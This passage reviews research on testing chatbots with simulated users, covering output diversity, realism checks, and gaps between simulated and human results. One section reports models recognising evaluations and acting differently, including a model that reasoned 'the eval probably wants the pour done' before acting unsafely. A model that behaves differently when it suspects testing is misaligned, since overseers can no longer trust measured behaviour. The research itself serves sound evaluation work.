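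Suppose a model would open a refund chat with a polite explanation 60% of the time, a blunt demand 30% of the time and a question about the policy 10% of the time. Suppose also that the extra reward for typical text squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The polite explanation then rises to 78% and the blunt demand falls to 20%. The question about the policy falls to 2%, even though nobody judged it to be a bad opening.

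Several studies support this account. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) summarises earlier work in which training on preferences reduced diversity, while training on example answers preserved it. Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouse stories through the public training data of one model, OLMo 3. The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used as example answers, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those in the final reinforcement learning stage. These percentages are far below the 88.3% in the models' own stories, so the training must have amplified a small part of its data.

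Typicality bias may not be the only cause. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that models also learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in OLMo 3's training stories. That would leave lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. Ivey and colleagues also tried base models, which have had no training on preferences or instructions. These tended to be better at ending conversations, but their messages were no closer to real users' messages. So preference training may explain why generated texts are alike, but may not be the main reason they differ from human ones.

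### Measuring variety

The simplest diversity measure is the chance that two randomly chosen items are the same. Mozo Quesada and colleagues applied it to the names of fictional characters:

P = Σ c(c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of characters, c is the number with a particular name, and the sum runs over all the names. If 40 of the shop's 200 customers are called Margaret and the other 160 all have different names, P is (40 × 39)/(200 × 199), or 3.9%. In stories by 20 models, P averaged 7.3% when the researchers did nothing to prevent repetition. A tester can calculate the same figure for anything that can be counted, such as the fault the customer reports or the way the conversation ends.

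Evaluators can use embeddings to compare whole dialogues without choosing what to count. The usual score is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs. A higher score is meant to indicate more variety, but it depends heavily on wording and subject. For example, five customers might return a kettle, a lamp, a tent, a coat and a drill. If each one waits for the chatbot to ask what is wrong, names the fault and says thank you, the five dialogues will have quite different embeddings but follow the same steps, and will test only one of the chatbot's skills.

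In *SafeTalkCoach*, Tabarsi, Li and colleagues (2026) generated conversations about sexual health between parents and teenagers, and compared their system with simpler ones. Having one model write several dialogues from a single prompt gave the highest embedding diversity, at 0.41 compared with 0.30 for their own system, yet those dialogues followed nearly identical patterns. When a judge model compared sets of dialogues for variety in situations, parents' strategies and the course of the conversation, it rated the researchers' system above three of the simpler ones in 87% to 100% of comparisons. This is not independent proof, because the researchers chose criteria that matched the aims of their system. But *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on the variety of model output, describes the same problem in fiction, where stories have different wording but largely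 the same plot elements.

Neither measure shows whether the variety is realistic, because both look only at the generated set. Coverage compares that set with real conversations. In *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), a model describes how each real and simulated user behaves, and a program groups similar descriptions. Coverage is the percentage of groups containing real users that also contain at least one simulated user. One blunt customer among a thousand simulated ones would be enough to cover all blunt customers, so the researchers also compare the proportions of real and simulated users in each group. This method requires real conversations, which a tester may not have.

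### How much information similar dialogues contain

Similar dialogues make a test score less certain than the number of dialogues suggests. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people from one village, whose answers tend to be alike. They calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent interviews that would contain as much information:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

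Here n is the number of dialogues and r is the average correlation between the outcomes of any two. Suppose the refund chatbot passes 80% of 1,000 dialogues and r is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration. A failure in one dialogue then raises the chance of a failure in another only from 20% to 24%, but the effective sample size falls to 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20. The margin of error on the pass rate grows from about 2.5 percentage points to about 18.

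Generating more dialogues barely helps. With 10,000, the effective number is still just under 20, because it cannot exceed 1/r. Using several generators helps much more. If ten generators each wrote 100 dialogues, and outcomes were correlated only between dialogues from the same generator, the effective number would be 1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 168. Jiang and colleagues found that real generators resemble one another, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

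The calculation applies when the shop treats its generated customers as a sample of all the ways customers might behave. The dialogues are then correlated because they all share the habits of one model and one prompt. If the shop only wants to know how its chatbot does with that one generator, 1,000 separate runs are close to 1,000 independent tests. Measuring r therefore requires scores from several generators. The two τ-bench success rates that Seshadri and colleagues obtained with different user models, 67.0% and 75.9%, would correspond to an r of roughly 0.02 and a maximum of about 50 effective dialogues. Two user models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and part of the difference may be chance.

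Comparing two chatbots on the same dialogues is less of a problem, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. Similarity among the dialogues may still favour one chatbot, especially if the model behind it also wrote them.

### Personas

The most common way to add variety is to give each simulated user a different persona. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found that personas make the vocabulary more varied, especially with larger models, but that detailed descriptions were not noticeably better than brief ones. Model-written prompts also remained significantly less diverse than those written by people.

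Personas add less variety to how simulated users behave. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, simulated users given personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented personas, still behaved alike when they asked for help with code. A persona such as "a retired teacher from Leeds" may change what a customer mentions without changing whether she answers questions, loses patience or leaves out the order number. The researchers had much more success when they compared real conversations, extracted the ways in which users' behaviour differed, and gave those attributes to the simulated users. For the refund shop, an instruction such as "answers only the last question asked" is probably more useful than a biographical persona.

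### Several candidates with stated probabilities

Another method, verbalized sampling, is meant to counteract typicality bias without retraining the model. The tester asks the model for five opening messages, each with an estimate of its probability, and picks one at random, weighted by those estimates. The list includes less typical messages that the model would rarely write if asked for only one.

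Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this on characters' names. They had the model write a story with blanks for the names and propose several sets of names with probabilities. Choosing among these sets reduced the chance that two characters shared a name by an average of 89%. When the researchers also counted the names already used and penalised the frequent ones, the reduction reached 95%. Banning the overused names worked badly, because the models began to overuse new ones and many of the replacements weren't real names.

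The stated probabilities may contribute little to the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers at once, and sometimes did worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers and covered 93% of the correct ones with the plain request, compared with 87% when probabilities were added. A small Llama model covered 92% with the plain request and 94% with probabilities. The gain may come mainly from asking for a list, since the model can then avoid repeating an answer it has just given.

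Verbalized sampling also handles each request separately, so 200 requests for five varied openings can all return the same five, which is why the running count helped. The probabilities are only the model's estimates. If it gives blunt openings a 5% probability but a third of real customers are blunt, the test will contain too few blunt openings however carefully the tester samples.

### Planning the moves before the words

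Neither method directly controls the course of a conversation. Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, tried to control it by separating what speakers do from how they say it. They used 2,500 real maths tutoring sessions in which every turn was labelled as one of 24 moves, such as giving a hint or expressing confusion. A small network learned to produce new sequences of moves, and a language model then wrote a sentence for each move.

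The network was a generative flow network, which produces each sequence with a probability proportional to its score. Here the score depended on how closely a sequence matched the patterns in the real sessions. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead trains a network to favour the highest-scoring sequences. When the researchers tried it with the same kind of score, most of the conversations were of one type. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Terra writing the sentences. The last column shows how easily a program could tell the conversations from real ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100.

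| Source of the tutoring conversations | Coverage of real sessions | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Other real sessions | 0.96 | 9 |
| Model writes everything | 0.09 | 95 |
| Moves planned by reinforcement learning | 0.17 | 94 |
| Moves planned by the flow network | 0.57 | 72 |

Planning with the flow network covered about six times as much of the real variety as letting the model write everything, although it still missed a good deal. The extra variety was also useful for training. A program trained on the planned conversations predicted whether a real student's confusion had been resolved with an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for one trained on unplanned conversations and 0.79 for one trained on real ones. But programs trained on generated conversations of any kind failed to recognise when a real session had drifted off topic.

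The method also needs a labelled set of real conversations, so a shop that has none can't use it. The move counts behind these results come from the plans, and Asthana and colleagues did not check whether the finished sentences made those moves. A planned expression of confusion could have come out as a polite, clear question.

Planning also left the surface of the text almost unchanged. The researchers repeated the experiment with the emotional-support chats in ESConv. Without surface features such as message length, the detection program's score fell from 96 for unplanned conversations to 58 for planned ones, but with those features it fell only from 98 to 97. Planned customers for the refund shop might therefore interrupt, change the subject and come back to the kettle later, but they would probably still write like a model. The test would still miss a chatbot that fails only on short,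 misspelled messages.

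## Whether people, judges and tested models can tell the difference

In a blind test, a person, a judge model or the model under test sees unlabelled real and generated dialogues and either rates them or guesses which are real. A detection program recognised the planned emotional-support chats almost as easily as the unplanned ones. Human readers are often much less accurate, and researchers commonly cite this lower accuracy as evidence that their simulated users are realistic.

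### Human readers

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) compares real phone calls with imitations by language models. The real calls came from Switchboard, a collection in which employees of Texas Instruments talked about an assigned topic. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two open models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, wrote six sets of imitations. In most sets, the speakers echoed each other's ideas and sentence structure more than real callers did, which the researchers call exaggerated alignment. Nearly every generated call opened with an exchange that included "how are you", compared with under 30% of the real ones, and some generated calls ended with the speakers arranging to meet.

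The researchers showed 741 people four turns from a call and 340 people a longer excerpt of at least 400 words. Each person decided whether the conversation was between two humans or came from bots.

In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) gave 50 psychology students a similar task. GPT-4o played patients with breathing problems, using summaries of existing transcripts, and answered the questions the doctor had asked the original patients. Half the students received a four-sentence hint that a computer's answers tend to be more formal, sometimes longer, and free of "um" and repeated words.

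If a test contains equal numbers of real and generated items, the readers' accuracy is

accuracy = 50% + (R − G)/2

where R is the share of real items that readers call human and G is the share of generated items that they call human. The table uses this formula to put the phone calls on the same scale as the patients.

| Test | Real items called human (R) | Generated items called human (G) | Accuracy |
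|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls, four turns | 44% | 38% | 53% |
| Phone calls, 400 words or more | 64% | 29% | 68% |
| Patients, no hint | 78% | 68% | 55% |
| Patients, with hint | 85% | 48% | 68% |

The share of generated dialogues that people take for human means little without the share of real dialogues they take for human. Students who were given no hint took 68% of GPT-4o's simulated patients for humans, but they called most of what they saw human. People who read four turns of a phone call, by contrast, judged even the real calls fake more than half the time.

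Accuracy also depends on the readers and on how much they see. Four sentences of advice raised the students' accuracy by 13 percentage points. Longer excerpts seem to have helped in the phone study, although those readers were also promised £1 for a correct answer and knew more about the calls' origins. It isn't always a problem if readers can recognise synthetic dialogue, because an artefact such as a missing "um" needn't affect the score.

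It is less clear what the readers noticed. Bietti says in Neuroscience News' *Why AI Conversations Still Sound Fake* that people can pick up on the exaggerated imitation, but the study's figures don't fit this well. One of the two Claude sets had the longest turns, averaging 84 words compared with 14 in the real calls, and its speakers echoed each other's ideas far more than real callers did. Yet readers called 48% of its long excerpts human, the highest share for any generated set. Vicuna and Wayfarer came closest to the real calls in both respects, but readers called only 18% and 16% of their excerpts human. This may be chance, since there were at most five conversations from each set. Readers also called only 29% of the real openings human. Few people have read a transcript of a phone call, so the readers were probably comparing these with their own idea of one.

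Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, obtained a similar result using conversations with real patients, a better reference than the doctors who played patients in the students' test. They analyzed 2,053 of these conversations, all with a health chatbot, then built a simulator with separate settings for the medical facts, the patient's emotional state, the conversational strategy and the style of writing. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time. The students were also right 55% of the time before anyone told them what to look for, so a hint might have helped these graders too.

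Kazemi and colleagues asked for ratings instead of guesses. Three experts rated 99 snippets from the bullying chats, with the source unlabelled, on a scale from 1 to 5. For plausibility as exchanges between teenagers, the chats that teenagers had acted out averaged 4.38, Llama's 4.36, GPT-4o's 4.11 and Grok-2's 4.04. The experts also rated how realistically the bullies, victims and supporters behaved for their roles, and Grok-2 scored 4.71, above the teenagers' 4.51. Yet Grok-2's bullies swore about four times as often as those played by teenagers, and its supporters did almost nothing but defend the victim. The snippets showed each speaker's role, so the experts may have given higher ratings to behaviour that fitted that role.

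The experts hardly agreed on which snippets were more realistic. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was −0.03 for the exchanges and 0.07 for the roles. Kazemi and colleagues prefer another measure, which gave 0.86 and 0.79, because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the ratings are 4 or 5. The experts did agree that almost everything looked realistic, but their ratings can't be used to separate scores as close as 4.38 and 4.36.

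### Judge models

Language models can be even worse at telling the difference. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated interviews that collect a heart patient's history before a consultation. One agent played the doctor and worked through questions based on clinical guidelines. The other played the patient, with a persona derived from real recordings. Three experts and a judge model, DeepSeek-v2, scored 50 real and 50 generated interviews out of 10 on four criteria: whether the speakers kept to their roles, the doctor's questions followed the required order, the facts stayed consistent, and the text was free of errors. The table shows the range of average scores across the criteria.

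| Scored by | Real interviews | Generated interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 9.67 to 10 | 7.51 to 8.49 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 8.78 to 9.18 | 8.40 to 9.06 |

The experts saw a clear difference and the judge saw almost none, perhaps partly because the interviews had already been adjusted to satisfy another language model. Before the evaluation, that model scored every generated interview on the same four criteria. If the average was below 7.2, a model rewrote the faulty passages, and the system kept a revision only if it raised the score.

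The size of the experts' gap is uncertain. Li and colleagues do not report hiding from the experts which interviews were real. When they compared their system with simpler versions of itself, human raters scored its interviews 9.17 to 9.56, well above the 7.51 to 8.49 in the table. They do not explain the difference, but raters may be stricter when they have just read real interviews and more generous when the alternatives are poor. The paper also reports strong agreement between the judge and the experts, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of up to two points. The criteria concern quality more than realism, so a real patient who contradicts herself about when the pain began would lose points.

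A judge may notice more when it chooses between two texts than when it scores them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 pairs of programming sessions. One session in each pair was real, and in the other a language model had invented the software tools' responses. At first, GPT-5.4 took the invented session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, after the researchers gave that model more material, such as the original session and a copy of the code. But GPT-5.4 also wrote the invented responses, and a model may be bad at spotting its own mistakes.

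### How K-Bench checked its simulated patients

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is a clinical benchmark that tests how chatbots handle conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. A language model plays the patient in 200 scenarios of up to 20 turns. The researchers checked realism by calculation, using 50 spoken conversations between real users and Amanda, a mental health chatbot, for comparison.

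The researchers cut the real users' words into 1,658 chunks of about 20 words, did the same with the simulated patients' words, and converted every chunk into an embedding. They then compared the two sets on three measures, with lower values meaning greater similarity. The distance between a chunk and its closest counterpart in the other set averaged 0.404 to 0.486, depending on which of four models played the patient. The other two measures compared the sets' overall distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy was 0.017 to 0.024, and Fréchet distance was 0.056 to 0.076. Because the four models gave similar results, the researchers chose the cheaper GPT-4o to play the patients.

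Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two groups of real users would be. A distance of 0.4 would be reassuring if the real groups were also 0.4 apart, but worrying if they were only 0.1 apart. Cutting the text into chunks also removes the order of events. A patient who mentions suicidal thoughts in the first message and one who hints at them for ten turns could produce much the same chunks, although the second is a far harder test for a chatbot.

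The more serious gap is that none of the 50 real conversations involved risk, because the studies that supplied them had excluded users who showed signs of it. Vowels and colleagues compared these conversations only with those of simulated patients who were not at risk either, but 160 of the 200 scenarios do involve risk. The check therefore offers some evidence that the other 40 patients use realistic language, but none for the suicidal or abused patients who are the reason for the benchmark. Six clinicians who rated K-Bench transcripts also recorded whether the patient's responses were realistic, and their answers could extend the check to the high-risk conversations.

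### When the model under test recognises the test

It matters more when the tested model recognises the test, because this can change the behaviour being measured. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness". Some clues come from the task and others from its surroundings. A refund request that falls just outside the 30-day limit and also involves a hidden fault looks like an exam question. An order number such as 12345, or a shop database with only three customers, would reveal the test even if the request were ordinary.

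The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a way to separate clues in the testing software from clues in the invented scenarios. The researchers took records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, and ran the same everyday tasks inside the testing software. If a model becomes suspicious of these tasks, the software is responsible, but if it is suspicious only of the invented scenarios, the scenarios are responsible.

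If a prompt looks like a test, a model may give whatever answer seems likely to score well. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, offers some evidence. In dangerous tasks, three models behaved unsafely less often when their visible reasoning included a suspicion that they were being tested. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely 24% of the time with that suspicion and 39% without it. If the suspicion caused the caution and arose in half the test cases, the measured unsafe rate would be 31.5%, while the rate in ordinary use, without that suspicion, would be 39%.

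The cause is doubtful, however, since an especially blatant danger could make a model both suspicious and careful. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes and quotes an episode in which a model that suspected a test acted unsafely. The model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated test, but then concluded that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that models may misbehave in tests because the researchers seem to expect it. A tester therefore can't assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

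In the same study, even when their instructions said they were dealing with real users, models indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were being tested. The rates were similar or higher when the instructions were blank. The wording of the messages seems to matter more than what the model is told about them.

Williams and colleagues made the most direct comparison between artificial tests and ordinary use. They had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and classify each as a test or as real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests in every group of conventional tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

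Those figures show what GPT-5.2 could recognise when asked. The researchers also searched its reasoning for unprompted suspicion during tests for scheming and for cheating on assigned tasks. References to an alignment test appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of these cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how others would check its work appeared in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. None of these tests was a chat with a simulated customer, so the rates for a refund test could be quite different.

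To remove most of the clues, Williams and colleagues started from real conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. All three measures of awareness then came within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. But the test ends after one reply, so a chatbot that needs three questions to find out about the leaking kettle can ask only the first.

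*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes related methods. LURE replays a record of real use and adds a test request at the end. Petri 2.0, a tool in which one model tests another, scores each of the tester's moves for realism and prompts a revision if the score is too low.

### Plausible conversations in the wrong proportions

A filter of this kind can make every message believable and still leave the set as a whole unrealistic. Most blind tests have the same weakness. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of medical agents, two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and judged whether a real patient could plausibly have said each of the patient's turns. They found the turns clinically plausible, but this does not show how often real patients say such things.

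The proportions matter because a chatbot's overall success rate is an average over different kinds of user:

S = Σ wₖ · sₖ

Here wₖ is the share of users of kind k and sₖ is the chatbot's success rate with them. Suppose the refund chatbot succeeds with 90% of customers who explain themselves clearly and 50% of those who are vague. If 80% of the simulated customers are clear, it scores 82%. If only 40% of real customers are clear, its real success rate is 66%. The score is 16 points too high even if each simulated customer perfectly imitates a real one.

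A reader who knew both proportions could be right 70% of the time in a blind test here by guessing "simulated" for every clear customer and "real" for every vague one. A reader who didn't know them would have to guess at random and would be right about half the time. An accuracy near 50% may therefore mean only that the readers don't know how often real customers are vague.

Matos and colleagues had four models judge how urgent patients' problems were, using five patient personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. They found that the way a patient communicates can significantly change the result. So the average score depends on how many patients of each kind the tester includes, even if people can barely tell the simulated patients from real ones.

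Several datasets did well on individual dialogues but have visible faults as a whole. The experts in the bullying study gave GPT-4o's snippets a respectable 4.11 for realism, but most of the experts saw bullying in only two thirds of them, compared with all of the teenagers' snippets. In Li and colleagues' heart interviews, the number of turns had a standard deviation of about 4.5 in the generated set and 12.3 in the real one. Nearly all the generated interviews run to about 42 turns, which is believable for one interview but not for thousands. The set leaves out patients who answer in a few words and patients who talk at length.

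*The Average Patient* (2026) examines the same problem in simulated psychiatric patients. Two real people with the same total symptom score can be in quite different states, as when one can't sleep and the other feels worthless. Simulated patients with the same total gave more similar answers, each close to those of an average patient. Some real patients are average, so a simulated patient can look realistic on its own. Changing the prompt, using published personas or choosing a larger model reduced the sameness but did not remove it. Giving the simulator the symptom profiles of real patients also helped.

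The best evidence that authenticity isn't enough comes from a comparison of two collections of real messages. OpenAI's conventional tests include Challenging Prompts, a collection of real users' messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues used it to predict whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with a new model. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions from a representative sample of real conversations were right 92% of the time. A blind test for authenticity couldn't have shown which collection would predict better, because real people wrote the messages in both.

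Even a representative sample did not predict GPT-5.4's rates better overall than assuming they would stay the same as the previous model's. It underestimated the rate of one fault by a factor of 21, mainly because the test software differed from the real service. The sample also has to be recent. Predictions based on the older conversations in WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

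Blind tests would be more informative if readers judged groups of dialogues. Suppose 40% of real customers wait for the chatbot to ask what is wrong before they mention the leak. One simulated customer who does this looks normal. If ten simulated customers chosen at random all do it, something is wrong, because ten real customers would all do it only about once in 10,000 times (0.4¹⁰). Readers would still have to know roughly how often real customers wait to be asked, which a shop can only learn from real conversations.

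## The same tasks with real people and with simulated users

The most direct way to check simulated users is to give real people the same tasks with the same chatbot and compare the results. When several teams did this, chatbots usually succeeded more often with simulated users than with people, sometimes by a wide margin. Simulated users were better for ranking chatbots than for estimating how often they succeed with people, as long as the chatbots differed clearly in quality.

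### People in the customer's role

The largest customer-service experiment used τ-bench, the test in which a customer with hidden instructions asks an agent to change an order or a flight. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 American crowd workers played the customer in all 165 tasks, with three people attempting each task. Then 31 language models played the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and the benchmark's usual program checked whether it had succeeded.

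The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the user, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one. That figure is the highest of 31, so it exaggerates the typical gap, but it is unlikely that most of the models differed from people in the same direction by chance. With four models trained to imitate users, the agent succeeded less often than with people. The researchers think these models followed the instructions badly. One of them sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

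GPT-4o, one of the 31, wrote quite differently from the people.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| With polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing a different plan | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a real person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, and had to try again after the agent failed to find the account. When the agent later asked which order it was, the person wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

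When a customer volunteers a fact, the agent doesn't have to ask for it. A simulated customer's lack of frustration also makes the agent's job easier. When the agent looked up the wrong reservation in an airline task, the real customer repeated "Wrong reservation" and left the agent to find its own mistake. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked for help and suggested which booking to try next.

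This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because the people and the models differed in all these ways at once. In addition, the experiment's measure of frustration counts certain words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

The researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person on 50 of the tasks. They gave it a new prompt with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, and show frustration after errors.

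| Measure | People | Default prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages proposing a different plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Overall match with people (out of 100) | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it became about twice as uncertain as the people, and it expressed less emotion than before despite the instruction to show frustration. The overall match got worse, as measured by an index that combines behaviour, success rates and ratings of the agent. The researchers describe this as a small initial experiment and conclude only that better prompting is not straightforward.

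### Errors that an average hides

Simulated users can produce the right overall success rate even when the rate for every kind of task is wrong. Suppose the refund chatbot succeeds with simulated customers in 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and with real customers in 70% and 50%. If easy and hard cases are equally common, both averages are 60%, although the simulated rates are off by 20 points for both.

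Calibration error measures this by comparing success rates separately at each level of difficulty:

E = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people on tasks at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. In the refund example, E is 20 percentage points.

Seshadri and colleagues introduced this measure in the study where the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also had people play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose these tasks, they ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of the 18.

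The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50% of the time with the simulated customers. These averages are less than five points apart, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of five simulated runs.

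### How sorting the tasks adds to the error

Part of this error probably comes from the way the team sorted the tasks, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. If the agent has a 20% chance of success on a task, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the task will count as one with a 0% success rate. On the next attempt the agent would still have a 20% chance, whoever plays the customer. Similarly, a task that the agent passes five times by luck will count as one with a 100% success rate. Because the same five runs both sorted the tasks and supplied the simulated success rates, those rates would seem too low on the hardest tasks and too high on the easiest even if simulated customers behaved exactly like people.

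The size of the effect depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose their true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Tasks with k successes in five runs have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7, which is 14% rather than 0% for tasks with no successes and 86% rather than 100% for tasks with five. Perfect simulated users would therefore have an average calibration error of 8.6 points across the six levels. With three tasks per level and a limited number of participants, chance would raise this to roughly 12 points.

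On that assumption, sorting accounts for about half of the 30.8% at the lowest level. It can't explain the 39.0% at the fourth level, where the expected rate is 57%, although one or two unusual tasks could. Seshadri and colleagues also repeated the simulation with a prompt that limited polite phrases, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. About that many would move by chance in any repeat if true success rates are spread evenly, though they take the movement as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt.

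Evaluators can avoid the problem by sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring success with another. The 451-person study comes close to this, because it defines a task's difficulty as the average success rate across all 31 simulated customers. Comparing one group of participants with another gave a calibration error of 8.1 points, a realistic target for a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had an error of 8.1 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 8.6 and GPT-3.5-turbo had 33.9.

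These results are more encouraging than the overall success rates, though the best of 31 models will look good partly by luck. They also show that writing like a person and producing the right success rates are different abilities, so a tester who needs accurate rates can't choose a simulator by how human its messages sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the overall match with people, while GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 but had a calibration error of 17.2 points.

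### Differences between groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues' study compared different groups of people with the same simulated customers. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table gives the results by group.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
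| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the average success rate almost exactly matched the simulated rate of 50%, and sorting and chance alone could produce an error of about 11.7 points. The study therefore offers little evidence that simulated customers misrepresent this group. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulated rate was more than ten points too high. Sorting can't explain the difference between the groups, because both were given tasks from the same set of 18.

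The difference in success rates remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were that old. The cause is unclear. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details with speakers of this dialect (39.0% of conversations against 25.2%), for instance by exchanging the right product for the wrong version. Yet the two groups' messages were about the same length and equally polite. Since race and dialect coincide completely in the sample, the researchers can't separate their effects.

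The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. When the team gave the simulated customer a local name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya. They sorted the tasks again each time, so chance may account for much of both changes.

The refund shop's simulated test could predict success well for some customers and badly for others. An overall comparison with people would not reveal this, so the shop would need to recruit enough participants from each group and look at each group's results separately.

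### Simulated patients in the Oxford study

The medical study by Bean and colleagues found a larger gap than either customer-service experiment. Participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ about one of ten invented cases, then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose where to seek care. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 simulated conversations, ten for each combination of case and chatbot. The simulated patients named at least one relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while people did so less than 34.5% of the time with every chatbot. The simulated patients chose the right kind of care 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people.

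When people used the chatbots, information got lost at two points. The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full case description, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message left out important information. Participants then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots typically mentioned two or three conditions, and many people couldn't tell which ones fit.

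A simulated patient has an advantage at both points. It has the whole case in its prompt and is good at summarising text. The prompt described it as having no medical knowledge, but that doesn't remove the knowledge. GPT-4o on its own named a relevant condition in 94.7% of the cases, so it could probably also recognise one in a chatbot's list.

Bean and colleagues also asked whether the simulated results at least showed which cases people would find difficult. For each chatbot, they fitted a line through the ten cases to predict human accuracy from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients score ten points higher on one case than another, people are predicted to score ten points higher on it too. A slope of 0 would mean that the simulated score doesn't help predict human accuracy.

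| Chatbot | Slope for naming a condition | Slope for choosing care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

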